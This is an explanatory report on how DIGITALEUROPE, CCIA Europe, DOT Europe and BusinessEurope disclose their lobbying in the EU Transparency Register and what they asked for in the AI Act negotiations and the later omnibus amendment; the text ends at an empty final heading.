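# Tech trade associations' EU Transparency Register entries and AI Act positions

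## What must a trade association tell the EU about its lobbying?

The AI Act is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 and then negotiated the final text with the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The law entered into force in August 2024. Companies that build or sell AI lobbied on the text, and they still lobby on how the EU applies and amends it, both in their own names and through trade associations.

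A trade association is an organisation funded by member companies with common interests. Its staff collect the members' views, settle on a shared position and present it to officials and politicians in papers, meetings and replies to public consultations. Campaigners argue that this also lets a large company lobby without using its own name.

Four associations are relevant here. DIGITALEUROPE represents digital technology companies and national technology associations. CCIA Europe is the Brussels office of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a US body. DOT Europe, formerly EDiMA, represents internet companies. BusinessEurope is a confederation of national business federations and covers every industry and most areas of EU policy.

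Most public information about the money and staff behind this lobbying comes from the Transparency Register, an online database of organisations that lobby the EU. Parliament and the Commission set it up in 2011. The Council joined under the *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (2021), published in the Official Journal of the European Union. That agreement still sets the rules. By the end of 2022 the register had more than 12,000 entries, according to a 2024 audit by the European Court of Auditors. Registrants write their own entries and are responsible for their accuracy. A small secretariat staffed by all three institutions checks the entries.

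### What counts as lobbying

The 2021 agreement covers any activity that aims to influence EU policy, legislation or decision-making. This includes meetings, consultation replies, position papers, draft amendments, open letters, opinion polls, commissioned research and publicity campaigns. It also includes efforts to influence how the EU implements a law, so lobbying over guidelines for the AI Act after 2024 still belongs in an association's entry.

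Trade associations do not have to report some of their activities. Advice to members on how to comply with existing law is exempt, as are answers to an institution's direct and specific request for facts, data or expertise. Talks between employers and unions in the EU's formal "social dialogue" are also exempt. BusinessEurope takes part in those talks on the employers' side, so it should leave that work out of its figures but count the rest of its contacts with the institutions.

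The agreement also counts lobbying by company staff as an association's activity if they act exclusively on the association's behalf. This covers, for example, a technology company's employee who presents an association's position to an official solely on its behalf.

### The entry, field by field

The EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines* describe a form with fifteen headings. Under the early headings, an organisation gives its name, legal form, addresses and goals, and identifies the person legally responsible for it and the person in charge of its EU relations. An organisation with offices in several countries should submit a single registration covering all of them.

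**Interests represented.** A registrant states whether it promotes its own or its members' interests, acts for clients, or represents no commercial interest, and this choice determines what it must disclose about money. A trade association whose members are businesses belongs in the first category, even if it is itself a not-for-profit, and must estimate its lobbying costs. A charity or think tank without commercial interests must instead publish its whole budget and name any contributor that gave more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of that budget. A trade association does not have to do either. It lists its members but does not have to disclose what each one pays, so a reader cannot tell from the entry whether a few large companies provide most of its income.

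The association names the EU laws, proposals and policies it has tried to influence. Under the guidelines, it should give specific titles rather than broad areas such as "environment". It also describes related publications and events, and any cross-party groups of MEPs (members of the European Parliament) it takes part in. The Commission's computer systems add the association's published meetings with senior Commission officials, its seats on Commission expert groups and the consultations it has answered.

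The association states how many people lobby for it and what share of a full working week each spends on it, choosing from 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The register converts these figures into full-time equivalents (FTE). In the guidelines' example, three employees lobby for 40, 20 and 10 hours a week, which adds up to 70 hours, or 1.75 FTE if a full week is 40 hours. Interns, volunteers and people on someone else's payroll also count.

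The entry lists the people at the association who hold passes to the European Parliament's buildings, and the association must include all of them in its headcount. The number of passes is a poor measure of staff because a pass-holder may lobby for only a few hours a week.

**Members and affiliations.** One box lists the organisations the association belongs to, and another lists its members. Because membership changes, the guidelines recommend linking to a members' page on the association's own website. This keeps the information current but makes past membership harder to trace, because an old copy of the entry contains the link but not the names.

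A trade association must declare any EU grants towards its running costs and name the consultancies or law firms it hired to lobby for it, with a cost range for each. It must also report its estimated total yearly lobbying costs as one of 33 bands, ranging from under €10,000 to €10 million or more. The bands are €250,000 wide between €1 million and €3 million, and €500,000 wide from there up to €7 million. An association in the band from €6,000,000 to €6,499,999 could therefore spend almost €500,000 more without changing its entry, or move up a band by spending a few euros more, depending on where in the band it started.

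The cost band covers the last financial year for which the association has closed its accounts, while the headcount should be current. An entry updated in January 2026 might well list costs for 2024 and staff for 2026. Dividing one by the other therefore gives a rough cost per lobbyist at best.

### How an association works out its costs

To reach its total, the association adds up seven kinds of spending:

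- pay and benefits for lobbying staff, according to their FTE;
- a proportionate share of rent, equipment and other office costs;
- campaigns, advertising, events and publications;
- travel and fees for attending events;
- consultants and other outside help;
- membership fees for other bodies that lobby;
- any other cost of lobbying.

The guidelines give the example of an organisation with 25 employees that spends €100,000 a year on its offices, or €4,000 per person. If five full-time equivalents lobby, it counts €20,000 of that as lobbying costs. An association that also does a lot of other work, such as running training courses or advising members on compliance, can therefore have a total budget far above its declared lobbying costs.

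A company must include a proportion of the membership fees it pays to associations in its own lobbying figure. If an association spends 60% of its time on lobbying that the register covers, each registered member should count 60% of its fee. A company that pays such an association €200,000 therefore adds €120,000 to its own costs, and the association counts the same €120,000 when it spends the money on its lobbyists. The guidelines expressly allow this double counting to avoid understating the sums. Anyone who adds the companies' declared costs to those of their associations will therefore count some of the money twice.

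The company then includes the fee in its total. It lists the associations it belongs to but publishes no separate figure for any of them. It must keep a record of its calculation in case the secretariat asks for it, but the record is not public.

Registrants also do not break down their costs by individual law. An association may list the AI Act alongside laws on data, online platforms, cybersecurity or tax, but it reports a single cost band for all its lobbying. **No entry in the register shows what an association spent on lobbying over the AI Act.** Consultancies give slightly more detail, publishing a revenue range for each client and the files they worked on, but one range still covers all of that client's files. Any euro figure for AI Act lobbying by these four associations must therefore come from another source or from a guess about how they divided their time.

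### What registration opens, and what happens to those who break the rules

Registration buys access. Parliament gives long-term passes only to registered lobbyists, and issues 6,000 to 7,000 of them a year, according to a presentation by three officials from the secretariat, Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel (2025), in *Transparency in European Public Affairs*. Lobbyists also need an entry to speak at or co-host events in Parliament, to take part in MEPs' cross-party groups and to represent an interest on a Commission expert group. The institutions have widened the circle of people who may hold meetings only with registered lobbyists, as the rules in the European Court of Auditors' audit and in the presentation by Navarro and colleagues show:

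| Institution | Registration necessary to meet, 2021–2024 | Registration necessary to meet, now |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | Commissioners, their private offices, the Secretary-General, directors-general | The same people, plus directors, heads of unit and all other managers |
| Council's secretariat | The Secretary-General and directors-general | No change |
| Parliament | Nobody | Managers from head of unit up to the Secretary-General |

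The Commission's change took effect on 1 January 2025, as the EU Transparency Register's notice *IMPORTANT* (2024) announced, and Parliament's followed that May. Both came after the AI Act had been negotiated. During the negotiations, a lobbyist could meet a Commission head of unit without registering, and the Commission published only the meetings of its most senior people. In Parliament, only committee chairs and the MEPs leading work on a file had to publish their meetings with lobbyists until November 2023, when the duty was extended to all MEPs. That was a few weeks before the negotiators reached a deal. The meetings published from those years are therefore only a partial record of who met whom.

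MEPs may still meet unregistered lobbyists, although Parliament advises against it. The auditors also pointed out that emails and unscheduled phone calls do not count as meetings under any of these rules.

The agreement has "mandatory" in its title, while the EU Transparency Register's guidelines describe registration as voluntary. Both words are defensible. No law obliges anyone to register, and an organisation that never asks for a pass or a meeting with a senior official can publish papers and write to MEPs without an entry. But staying out is hardly practical for an association that depends on regular contact with the Commission. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign for tighter lobbying rules, call the register "imperfect" and "voluntary" on LobbyFacts, their database of current and past register entries. They demand a legally binding register with effective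 sanctions for inaccurate data.

The sanctions are mild. The 2021 agreement cannot impose fines because it is a deal between institutions, not legislation. Germany's lobbying law, by comparison, allows fines of up to €50,000 for an intentional breach. At EU level, the secretariat can suspend or remove an entry. In a serious case, it can also bar the lobbyist from registering again for 20 working days to two years and publish that decision.

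Anyone may complain about an entry within a year of the alleged breach, with supporting evidence. If the complaint is mainly about wrong or incomplete information, and the registrant corrects it within 20 working days of hearing of the complaint, the secretariat closes the case and the entry stays. An association that had understated its costs could avoid a penalty this way. The auditors found that the secretariat removed an average of 990 registrants a year between 2019 and 2022, nearly all for failing a quality check or missing the compulsory yearly update. Only six removals followed a complaint and an investigation, and one of those came with a ban.

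The audit also found duplicate registrations, missing data and inconsistent financial figures across the register, but it did not single out the four associations. The secretariat tightened its checks in 2021, when it began vetting new applicants before publishing their entries, and in 2024 it also checked 4,441 existing entries. The cost band is still the registrant's own estimate.

### The law they lobbied on

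The AI Act sets rules according to risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels. The highest level covers banned practices, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. High-risk AI comes next and carries the heaviest duties, including risk management, documentation and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as sorting job applications or deciding on loans, or because it is a safety component of a product that other EU laws already regulate, such as a medical device. Limited-risk systems are subject to transparency duties. For example, chatbot users should know that they are dealing with a machine. The Act does not regulate most other AI.

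Duties also depend on a company's role. A provider develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses it. A software firm that sells a recruitment tool is a provider, and the employer that screens applicants with it is a deployer. Associations whose members include both have an interest in how the law distinguishes the two roles.

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI), meaning models with many different uses. Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). The chapter covers large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series, Google's Gemini and the models of the French company Mistral. It gave their developers a direct stake in a law that was originally about particular uses of AI.

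The EU published the Act on 12 July 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August. Its bans applied from 2 February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) from 2 August 2025, though GPAI providers could not be fined until a year later. Most of the remaining rules, including those for high-risk uses such as hiring, were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products on 2 August 2027. A 2026 amendment, the AI omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products to 2 August 2028.

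## How much do the four associations declare, and who are their members?

BusinessEurope declares at least €6 million a year for lobbying the EU, about eight times as much as DOT Europe. This figure comes from LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), which uses register data of 11 May 2026. Most other figures in the table are older. LobbyFacts' *BUSINESSEUROPE* page copies the association's entry of December 2024, its *DOT Europe* page dates from April 2024, and its *Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA)* page has no data after September 2021. *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* (Marinescu, 2025) takes DIGITALEUROPE's number of Parliament passes and the growth of its lobbying budget, but not the budget itself, from a study by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl.

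| Association | Declared yearly cost | Lobbyists (FTE) | Parliament passes | High-level Commission meetings | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BusinessEurope | €6,000,000–6,499,999 for 2023; at least €6 million in May 2026 | 31 (Dec 2024) | 18 (Dec 2024) | 451 (Dec 2024); about 600 (2026) | National business federations |
| DIGITALEUROPE | Up €1.25 million from 2023 to Oct 2025 | – | 27 (Oct 2025) | – | Companies and national technology associations |
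| DOT Europe | €700,000–799,999 for 2023 | 4 (Apr 2024) | 3 (Apr 2024) | 36 (Apr 2024) | Internet companies |
| CCIA | €400,000–499,999 for 2018 | 4 (Sept 2021) | 5 (Sept 2021) | 49 (Sept 2021) | Technology companies |

The costs in the CCIA row are for 2018, three years before the Commission proposed the AI Act, and CCIA has since registered again under a new number. The row therefore doesn't show what the association spends today.

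*The Lobby Network* (2021), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, put DIGITALEUROPE's budget at €1.25 million, DOT Europe's at €500,000 and CCIA's at €400,000. The lower end of DOT Europe's budget band had risen by roughly 40% by 2023. If DIGITALEUROPE's budget stayed the same from 2021 to 2023, the later rise of €1.25 million would have doubled it to €2.5 million. That total is an estimate, not a declared band, and the true figure is higher if the budget also grew before 2023.

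BusinessEurope declares costs of €194,000 to €210,000 per lobbyist, and DOT Europe declares €175,000 to €200,000. The ranges are similar, so on this rough check neither entry looks unusual compared with the other.

The meeting counts are harder to interpret. BusinessEurope's total rose by about 150 between December 2024 and the 2026 report. Some of the increase may be due to the Commission's stricter rules on meetings. DOT Europe's 36 meetings include three entries for 16 September 2022, all with the same member of Commissioner Thierry Breton's private office. Two concern product liability and the third has no subject yet, so they may well be one meeting. None of the 36 entries lists AI as its subject. DOT Europe may still have discussed the AI Act with lower-ranking officials, whose meetings the Commission did not publish at the time.

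AI is also a small part of the EU files listed in the entries. DOT Europe lists "AI" as one of 25 files. BusinessEurope's entry of December 2024 does not name the AI Act at all. It lists "all topics that matter to European companies" and gives examples, including the digital single market and a social dialogue programme for 2019–21. The association also sits on Commission expert groups on subjects as varied as minimum wages, fluorinated gases and biodiversity. Its €6 million covers its work on all these subjects.

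### Who belongs to them

DIGITALEUROPE has about 160 members, a figure calculated from its budget memorandum, *Approval of budget 2026* (2025), which equates 138 survey replies with 86% participation. Amazon is a member, according to The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report*.

DIGITALEUROPE's membership extends well beyond Big Tech. The 14 organisations that joined in 2025 include the arms manufacturer KNDS, the carmaker Renault, the hearing-aid maker Sonova and two American financial companies, JPMorgan and American Express. The association's director-general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, told The Brussels Times that its growth had been driven by the digitalisation of European industries such as manufacturing, defence and healthcare. The list of new members supports this, but it does not show how much the older members from the technology industry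 pay or how much influence they have.

DOT Europe is much smaller, with 21 members on 1 April 2026, all of them organisations, according to its German lobby register entry, Bundestag's *DOT Europe AISBL* (2026). Its EU entry of April 2024 names no companies and only links to a members' page. In its old entry, CCIA described its members as large, medium and small companies, from internet firms and equipment makers to financial service companies. LobbyControl calls CCIA and DOT Europe business associations "affiliated" with Big Tech, but its report does not list which of the five companies belong to each.

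Companies also list their associations in their own register entries. LobbyControl's *Lobby network of the top 20 companies* compiles those declarations. The associations listed include the US Chamber of Commerce and national business federations such as VNO-NCW in the Netherlands and the Czech Confederation of Industry.

BusinessEurope's members are national federations, so a company that belongs to its national federation is linked to BusinessEurope indirectly, through that federation. Some companies declare a more direct link. LobbyControl noted that the Dutch airline KLM lists BusinessEurope among its affiliations. An "affiliation" in the register need not mean full membership with a vote, however.

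The LobbyFacts copy of BusinessEurope's 2024 entry shows "None declared" under "member organisations". This is weak evidence that the association left the field blank, because LobbyFacts depends on data from the register's secretariat, and a change of format interrupted that supply in September 2021. The copy lists three affiliations (the think tanks EPC and CEPS, and the accounting standards body EFRAG) but none of the federations that the confederation represents.

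### DIGITALEUROPE's accounts

The memorandum, which DIGITALEUROPE sent to its members on 11 December 2025, allows a rough check on its lobbying budget. Its main figures, in millions of euros, are these:

| | 2025 forecast | 2026 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Membership fees | 6.83 | 7.45 |
| External projects | 1.33 | 1.48 |
| Sponsorship | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| **Total income** (with smaller items) | **9.24** | **10.08** |
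| Staff costs | 7.37 | 8.48 |
| **Total expenses** (with smaller items) | **9.47** | **10.77** |

The €2.5 million lobbying estimate is about 26% of expenses for 2025, though the years do not match exactly because an entry from October 2025 covers an earlier financial year. The share is not unusual. CEFIC, the chemical industry's association, declares €12.29 million for lobbying out of a total budget of €47.3 million, which is also 26%.

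The register's rules allow DIGITALEUROPE to leave out a good part of the rest. It earmarks the €1.33 million from external projects for staff costs, and if the staff on those projects do not lobby, their pay does not count. That leaves expenses of €8.14 million. The €2.5 million estimate would then be right if about 31% of that went on lobbying the EU and the remainder on other things, such as advising members on compliance, answering the institutions' direct requests for information and recruiting new members.

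Lobbying outside the EU does not count either, and DIGITALEUROPE does some. Its security campaign is partly about NATO, and a 2026 lobbying report published by the US Senate lists the association's work on American AI policy, including the White House's AI Action Plan and a programme to promote AI exports.

Still, seven-tenths is a lot for an association like this one to exclude from its lobbying costs. DIGITALEUROPE ties staff assessments to members' ratings of its policy impact. It reported 12 closed-door roundtables in 2025 and direct engagement with 11 European commissioners and 35 ministers. Events that aim to influence EU policy count as lobbying. If half of the €8.14 million went on such work, the right figure would be about €4.1 million, which fits the memorandum's description of the association better than €2.5 million does. Only a breakdown of staff time could establish the correct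 figure.

In a reply to criticism from Corporate Europe Observatory, DIGITALEUROPE says it works "in accordance with EU transparency rules". The accounts do not contradict this.

In the same survey, 66 of the 138 members that replied made implementation of the AI Act a top priority for 2026, and 87 chose the EU's package to simplify its rules on AI, data and cybersecurity. DIGITALEUROPE said it would concentrate its resources on these and six other priorities, but it did not divide its budget between them.

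#### What a membership costs

DIGITALEUROPE budgets €110,000 a year for two full memberships that may go unpaid, which implies a full fee of about €55,000. Its members pay roughly €43,000 on average, so some evidently pay less than the full fee. Meta declares a lobbying budget of €10 million or more, at least 180 times that fee. If half of DIGITALEUROPE's work were lobbying, a member paying €55,000 would include €27,500 of its fee in its own declared lobbying costs, which is under 0.3% of Meta's total. A large company can therefore belong to an association for a small fraction of what it spends on lobbying in its own name, though these figures don't measure the influence that membership brings.

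### Do associations declare too little?

In its 2026 report, LobbyControl suspects that trade associations declare "only a fraction" of what they spend on influencing the EU. It gives the example of CropLife Europe, the pesticide industry's association, which declared up to €1.5 million for 2025. CropLife says most of its total budget goes on other work, such as scientific studies, advice to members and the promotion of open debate. LobbyControl replies that some of this could still be indirect lobbying under the register's wide definition. This doubt is reasonable, but it is based on CropLife's description of its work rather than its accounts.

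DOT Europe, by contrast, seems to declare nearly all its spending as lobbying. It collected between €740,001 and €750,000 in membership fees, its main source of funding, in 2025, according to its German entry. In the EU register, it declared lobbying costs of €700,000 to €799,999 for 2023. This comparison assumes that its income did not change greatly between those two years.

DOT Europe's entry in the German register reports five full-time equivalents for 2025 but zero lobbying expenses. It joined that register only in May 2026, so perhaps it counted its Brussels staff in the first field but only its spending on German lobbying in the second.

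The best evidence of wrong figures comes from a 2025 complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl about 28 registrants suspected of declaring too much or too little. The register's secretariat had 17 of them update their entries and removed seven, while the other four confirmed their figures, according to The Brussels Times' *Major companies found to be misreporting EU lobbying spending*. Before the complaint, in February, Corporate Europe Observatory's *The EU's lobby league table* (2025) had identified at least 12 entries with implausibly high budgets among 175 that declared €1 million or more.

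The campaigners put the resulting changes at €47.7 million. Organisations that had declared too little added only €2.45 million of this. Reductions accounted for €23.1 million, and the secretariat removed entries totalling €22.2 million, so about 95% of the total had been over-declared. One of the removed registrants, a business support organisation in the Belgian city of Charleroi, had declared up to €2 million but had no Parliament passes or recorded lobbying meetings.

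The inflated entries mostly belonged to obscure organisations that probably misunderstood the form, and a few very large errors make up most of the total, so overstatement is not necessarily the main problem among professional lobbyists. The organisations that declared too little were better known. Nestlé was short by €850,000 and the fertiliser company Yara by €600,000. The others included three industry groups, FoodDrinkEurope, EuropaBio and the European Round Table for Industry. Neither The Brussels Times nor LobbyControl named any of the four associations among its examples.

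Nobody who corrected an entry paid a penalty. In May 2026, after the clean-up, the campaigners still found 16 implausibly high budgets among 189 entries of €1 million or more.

### What the sector totals count

In October 2025 the campaigners put the technology industry's spending on EU lobbying at €151 million a year. That sum covers 733 companies and associations, although the headline of Kroet (2025), *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, attributes it to Big Tech. The ten largest spenders, including DIGITALEUROPE, account for €49 million of it, so Google, Amazon, Meta, Apple and Microsoft together declared less than a third of the total in their own names.

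The campaigners calculate such totals using the lowest figure in each cost band. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023) describes this method, and LobbyControl used it again in 2026. The method counts BusinessEurope's spending as €6 million even if it spent €6.49 million. For the smallest band, which runs from zero to €9,999, the 2023 calculation used the midpoint. The method makes a total too low if the entries are accurate.

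Membership fees, by contrast, may inflate combined totals, because a company and its association may both count the same money. In its 2026 report, LobbyControl left out consultancies and law firms to avoid double counting, but its description of the method does not mention deducting membership fees. The overlap cannot exceed what the associations declare, so for DOT Europe it is at most €799,999.

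Changes in who registers also weaken comparisons over time. Stieffatre (2025) reports in *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* that the total rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. Some of the later growth came from new registrants, including the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI, and some from stricter rules on meetings, which gave existing lobbyists a reason to register. The number of newcomers is unclear because Marinescu gives 565 registrants for 2023, whereas Corporate Europe Observatory counted 651 at the time.

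Corrections to declared figures can also look like growth in spending. *Amazon's EU lobbying spend hits €5M* (Kroet, 2024) reports that Amazon raised its declared figure for 2023 from €2.75 million to €5 million after campaigners complained. That correction alone could explain about half of the €4.27 million rise in Amazon's budget between the 2023 and 2025 studies.

LobbyControl's 2026 report gives a much smaller sum for the technology industry, €73 million, because it covers only the 23 companies and associations that declare €1 million or more. Meta declares the most, at least €10 million, followed by Amazon with €9 million, Apple with €8 million and Microsoft with €7 million. The sum excludes BusinessEurope's €6 million because LobbyControl counts BusinessEurope among the lobby groups that cover all industries, although BusinessEurope also lobbies on digital law.

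## What did the associations ask for in the AI Act?

All four associations said they supported a law that regulates AI according to risk. Before 2024, they argued mainly about how much software the law should cover and what it should require of companies that develop general-purpose models. After the Act became law, they mainly asked for more time.

### Which systems should the law cover?

In September 2021, five months after the Commission's proposal, DOT Europe (2021) asked for a definition of AI that left out purely statistical systems and linear programming, an old mathematical method for tasks such as finding the cheapest delivery schedule. That October, BusinessEurope asked in *The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* (2021) for the definition to cover only systems that display intelligent behaviour and act with some autonomy.

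The associations largely got their way on the definition of AI. BusinessEurope (2022) commended the Council for including autonomy in its definition. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Act trilogues* (2023) credited both the Council and Parliament with trying to match the definition used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Trilogues are the closed talks in which the Commission, Council and Parliament agree a final text.

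The scope of high-risk AI was harder to settle. The Commission had listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and the associations wanted a filter to exempt some listed systems from the full duties. DOT Europe wanted to limit the category to "dangerous and harmful" applications. BusinessEurope wanted the law to apply only where existing laws left a clear gap.

In October 2023, DIGITALEUROPE proposed that a system be classed as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and either made decisions by itself or materially influenced a person's decision. Under this proposal, software that ranks job applicants would probably be high-risk, but software that puts their CVs into a standard format would not.

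Parliament wanted companies that considered a listed system harmless to notify the authorities, who would have three months to object. DIGITALEUROPE warned of hundreds of notifications a month and delays of up to a year. It proposed that companies document their reasoning and show it on request. CCIA Europe's *Towards a balanced and future-proof AI Act* (2023) asked for notification to be voluntary.

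The final Act contains a filter that exempts, for example, systems that only perform a narrow or preparatory task. Companies document their own assessment, as DIGITALEUROPE had proposed, but the Act also made them register the exempt system in an EU database. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package* (2025) asked the EU to abolish the database, partly because it could show attackers where sensitive systems are in use.

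In an open letter to the negotiators that October, DOT Europe (2023) objected to their plan to classify as high-risk every listed system that profiles people. It wanted this to apply only where profiling had significant legal effects on the person.

### Who should answer for a general-purpose model?

BusinessEurope objected to any broad regulation of general-purpose AI as early as November 2022, saying this "defies the logic" of a risk-based law. It asked for an impact assessment first, because the Commission had not studied the effects of such rules.

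The associations mainly argued that risk comes from how a model is used. The same language model can draft a holiday email or rank job applicants, and its developer may not know which it is doing. The employer, or the firm that sells the employer a hiring tool, knows how the model is being used and can test the tool on realistic applications and arrange for a person to review the results. The associations therefore wanted the legal duties to fall on the company that chose the risky use, with the developer supplying documentation and technical help.

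CCIA Europe sought the narrowest duties for developers of general-purpose models. In July 2023 it wanted special duties only where the models were put to high-risk uses, and exemptions for developers that prohibited such uses in their instructions or used a model only in their own services. In a letter that September, about 15 associations, including CCIA, repeated the request to let developers prohibit high-risk uses (Agence Europe, 2023). DIGITALEUROPE likewise considered deployers "best positioned" to comply, since a developer cannot prevent every risk in every product built on its model. The employers' group Polish Confederation Lewiatan also argued in its *AI Act Trilogue Recommendations* (2023) that the deployer often decides what a system is for.

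CCIA Europe argued, for example, that rules on transparency and content safety would work better if they applied to ChatGPT rather than to GPT-3, the model underneath it. But OpenAI makes both, so the duty would stay with the same company. The harder case is a firm with 20 employees that builds a hiring tool on a model it bought from another company.

That firm would have to answer for a model it did not train and may not be able to inspect. If the model ranks women lower than men, the firm can test for the problem and perhaps work around it, but only the developer can retrain the model. The developer's other customers would each have to find and work around the same flaw. And if the developer's terms prohibit high-risk uses, the firm may not be able to build the tool lawfully.

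Some business groups shared this concern. DIHK, the umbrella body of the German chambers of commerce, wanted a moderate approach that would neither release model developers from all responsibility nor overregulate them. BusinessEurope was divided too. A footnote to its 2023 paper on general-purpose AI, *The AI Act's Final Stretch*, records that the Italian federation Confindustria had found no common position among its members.

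The associations wanted companies to share information along the AI supply chain. BusinessEurope asked for a duty to give the next company in the chain whatever information it needed to comply. In a joint statement of 27 November 2023, CCIA, DOT Europe and four other groups asked for a formal mechanism to share details of a model's capabilities and limits. This would help, but a company that knows about a flaw may not be able to fix it. CCIA Europe and DIGITALEUROPE also wanted companies to settle some of the details by contract, but a small customer has little power to negotiate with a large developer.

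DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement* (2023), which more than 30 people signed, mostly heads of national associations, also used costs to argue for lighter rules. Drawing on Commission data, it put the cost of placing one AI product on the market at well over €300,000 for a company with 50 employees. But this is the cost to the company selling the product, so freeing the model's developer from duties would not reduce it, and could raise it if the smaller company then had to do more of the testing.

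#### Heavier duties for the most capable models

In autumn 2023 the negotiators discussed a separate tier for the most powerful models, and all four associations objected. DOT Europe said that measures of scale, such as those the EU uses for very large online platforms, did not reflect the risk from a system's output. DIGITALEUROPE and its co-signatories said nobody could measure whether a model was "high-impact". BusinessEurope complained that "systemic risk" would add another notion of risk to a text that already had several.

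The associations were right that a model's size is a rough proxy for its danger. But regulating only how a model is used also leaves a gap. Someone who misuses a model to plan a cyberattack will not carry out a deployer's legal duties, so some safeguards have to be in the model before anyone uses it.

CCIA Europe, DOT Europe and DIGITALEUROPE also opposed new copyright rules. They pointed out that EU law already lets rightsholders opt out of having their works mined for data. CCIA Europe added that disclosure would amount to listing "all the content on the internet", although it described Parliament as asking only for a summary.

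The associations lost most of this argument. The Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models regardless of how the models are eventually used, adds more for models with systemic risk, and includes copyright provisions. But it also makes companies further down the chain responsible for the high-risk systems they create. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) distinguishes several types of these companies, including fine-tuners, which adapt a model, and integrators, which build it into a product.

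In June 2025, DIGITALEUROPE asked the EU to treat a company that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies someone else's model as a model provider only if the changes are substantial and produce a new general-purpose model. This would protect many smaller firms, as well as the large industrial companies among its members.

### The campaign for more time

By mid-2025 the high-risk rules were about a year from taking effect, and the technical standards were late. European standards bodies write these "harmonised standards", which turn a legal duty such as "manage risk" into concrete steps. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law.

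On 4 June 2025 DIGITALEUROPE reported that the first standards might not be ready before mid-2026, or the full set before December 2026. It asked that each high-risk requirement apply only 12 months after the relevant standard was published. On 26 June CCIA Europe called on EU leaders to "stop the clock" on the Act, including the rules for general-purpose models, which were due to apply about five weeks later.

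In *Simplifying the EU Digital Rulebook* (2025), BusinessEurope asked for at least 24 more months for high-risk AI. MLex's *EU digital rulebook needs to be simplified, trade association says* (2025) dates the paper to 17 July. One of BusinessEurope's examples was the energy sector, where governments had until July 2026 to identify critical infrastructure and the rules for AI safety components in that infrastructure were due to apply in August. That would have left energy companies a month to work out which systems needed certification.

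Companies could still comply despite these problems. DIGITALEUROPE acknowledged that they may prove compliance without harmonised standards, though at greater cost. The Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" if standards are late. DIGITALEUROPE wanted to delete that power, arguing that it discouraged companies from investing in the standards. Deleting it would leave companies with even less official guidance if the standards were delayed.

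Under the Act's "legacy clause", a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply can generally stay in use without complying, unless its design changes significantly. Each month of postponement therefore lets companies put more systems on the market that may never have to meet the rules. In *AI omnibus* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE wanted the clause to protect later units of the same model too.

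CCIA Europe also criticised the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025 to help developers comply with the Act. It called the code's safety measures too prescriptive, particularly on external evaluations, in which outsiders test a model. It also said that the copyright section went beyond the Act, for example by adding complaint procedures and requirements for search engines. Signing the code is voluntary, but CCIA Europe complained that signatories would be worse off than non-signatories. BusinessEurope asked for a grace period for the code.

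### What they wanted from the AI omnibus

The Commission proposed the omnibus on 19 November 2025. The dates now in the law, 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, were the latest possible dates in that proposal. The Commission could bring either date forward once it decided that standards and other support were ready. Companies would then have six months to comply with the rules for high-risk uses and 12 months for those on regulated products.

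This mechanism resembled DIGITALEUROPE's earlier idea of tying the rules to the standards, but the associations now preferred certainty about the dates. CCIA Europe's *Simplifying AI rules for a competitive Europe* (January 2026) called the mechanism "complex and arbitrary" and asked for the two latest dates to be fixed. In February, DIGITALEUROPE also wanted the two dates as the default, though it still found the link to standards sound in principle.

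The associations differed on tactics. DIGITALEUROPE wanted the EU to pass the delay at once as a separate law. It argued that the August deadline would otherwise force Parliament and the Council to rush the other changes. CCIA Europe suggested splitting the proposal only if the talks stalled.

DIGITALEUROPE's largest demand was that the AI requirements for all regulated products be set through the law for each sector, to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of checks. The Act already takes this route for some products, such as cars and aircraft, where the Commission must write the requirements into the sector's law before they apply. For others, including machinery, medical devices and radio equipment, the Act applies directly to the AI in them. In a joint letter of March 2026, reproduced in *45 Industry Associations Sign a Joint Statement to boost Europe's AI Competitiveness* (2026),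 DIGITALEUROPE and 44 other associations warned of duplicate requirements. The signatories represented manufacturing, healthcare, energy and digital technology.

CCIA Europe focused more on online services and generative AI. It asked for a 12-month grace period for transparency duties and for developers to be exempt from marking AI-generated code. It also objected to reserving simpler paperwork for small and medium-sized companies, arguing that a system's risk doesn't depend on the size of its maker. The argument about risk is fair, but paperwork is a greater burden for small companies.

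The two associations also disagreed about using data on characteristics such as ethnicity or health. CCIA Europe supported the Commission's plan to let companies use such data to detect bias in any AI system, not just high-risk ones. DIGITALEUROPE considered the plan's safeguards too rigid and preferred to regulate this use through data protection law.

BusinessEurope's requests covered more laws in less detail. Its *Omnibook* (2026) collects more than 100 complaints about EU rules, from aviation fuel to tax, and repeats the association's 2025 requests on AI. One entry concerns software that allocates tasks to workers, which can fall under the AI Act, data protection law and the law on platform work. BusinessEurope wanted a single risk assessment that would satisfy all three.

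### How the omnibus ended

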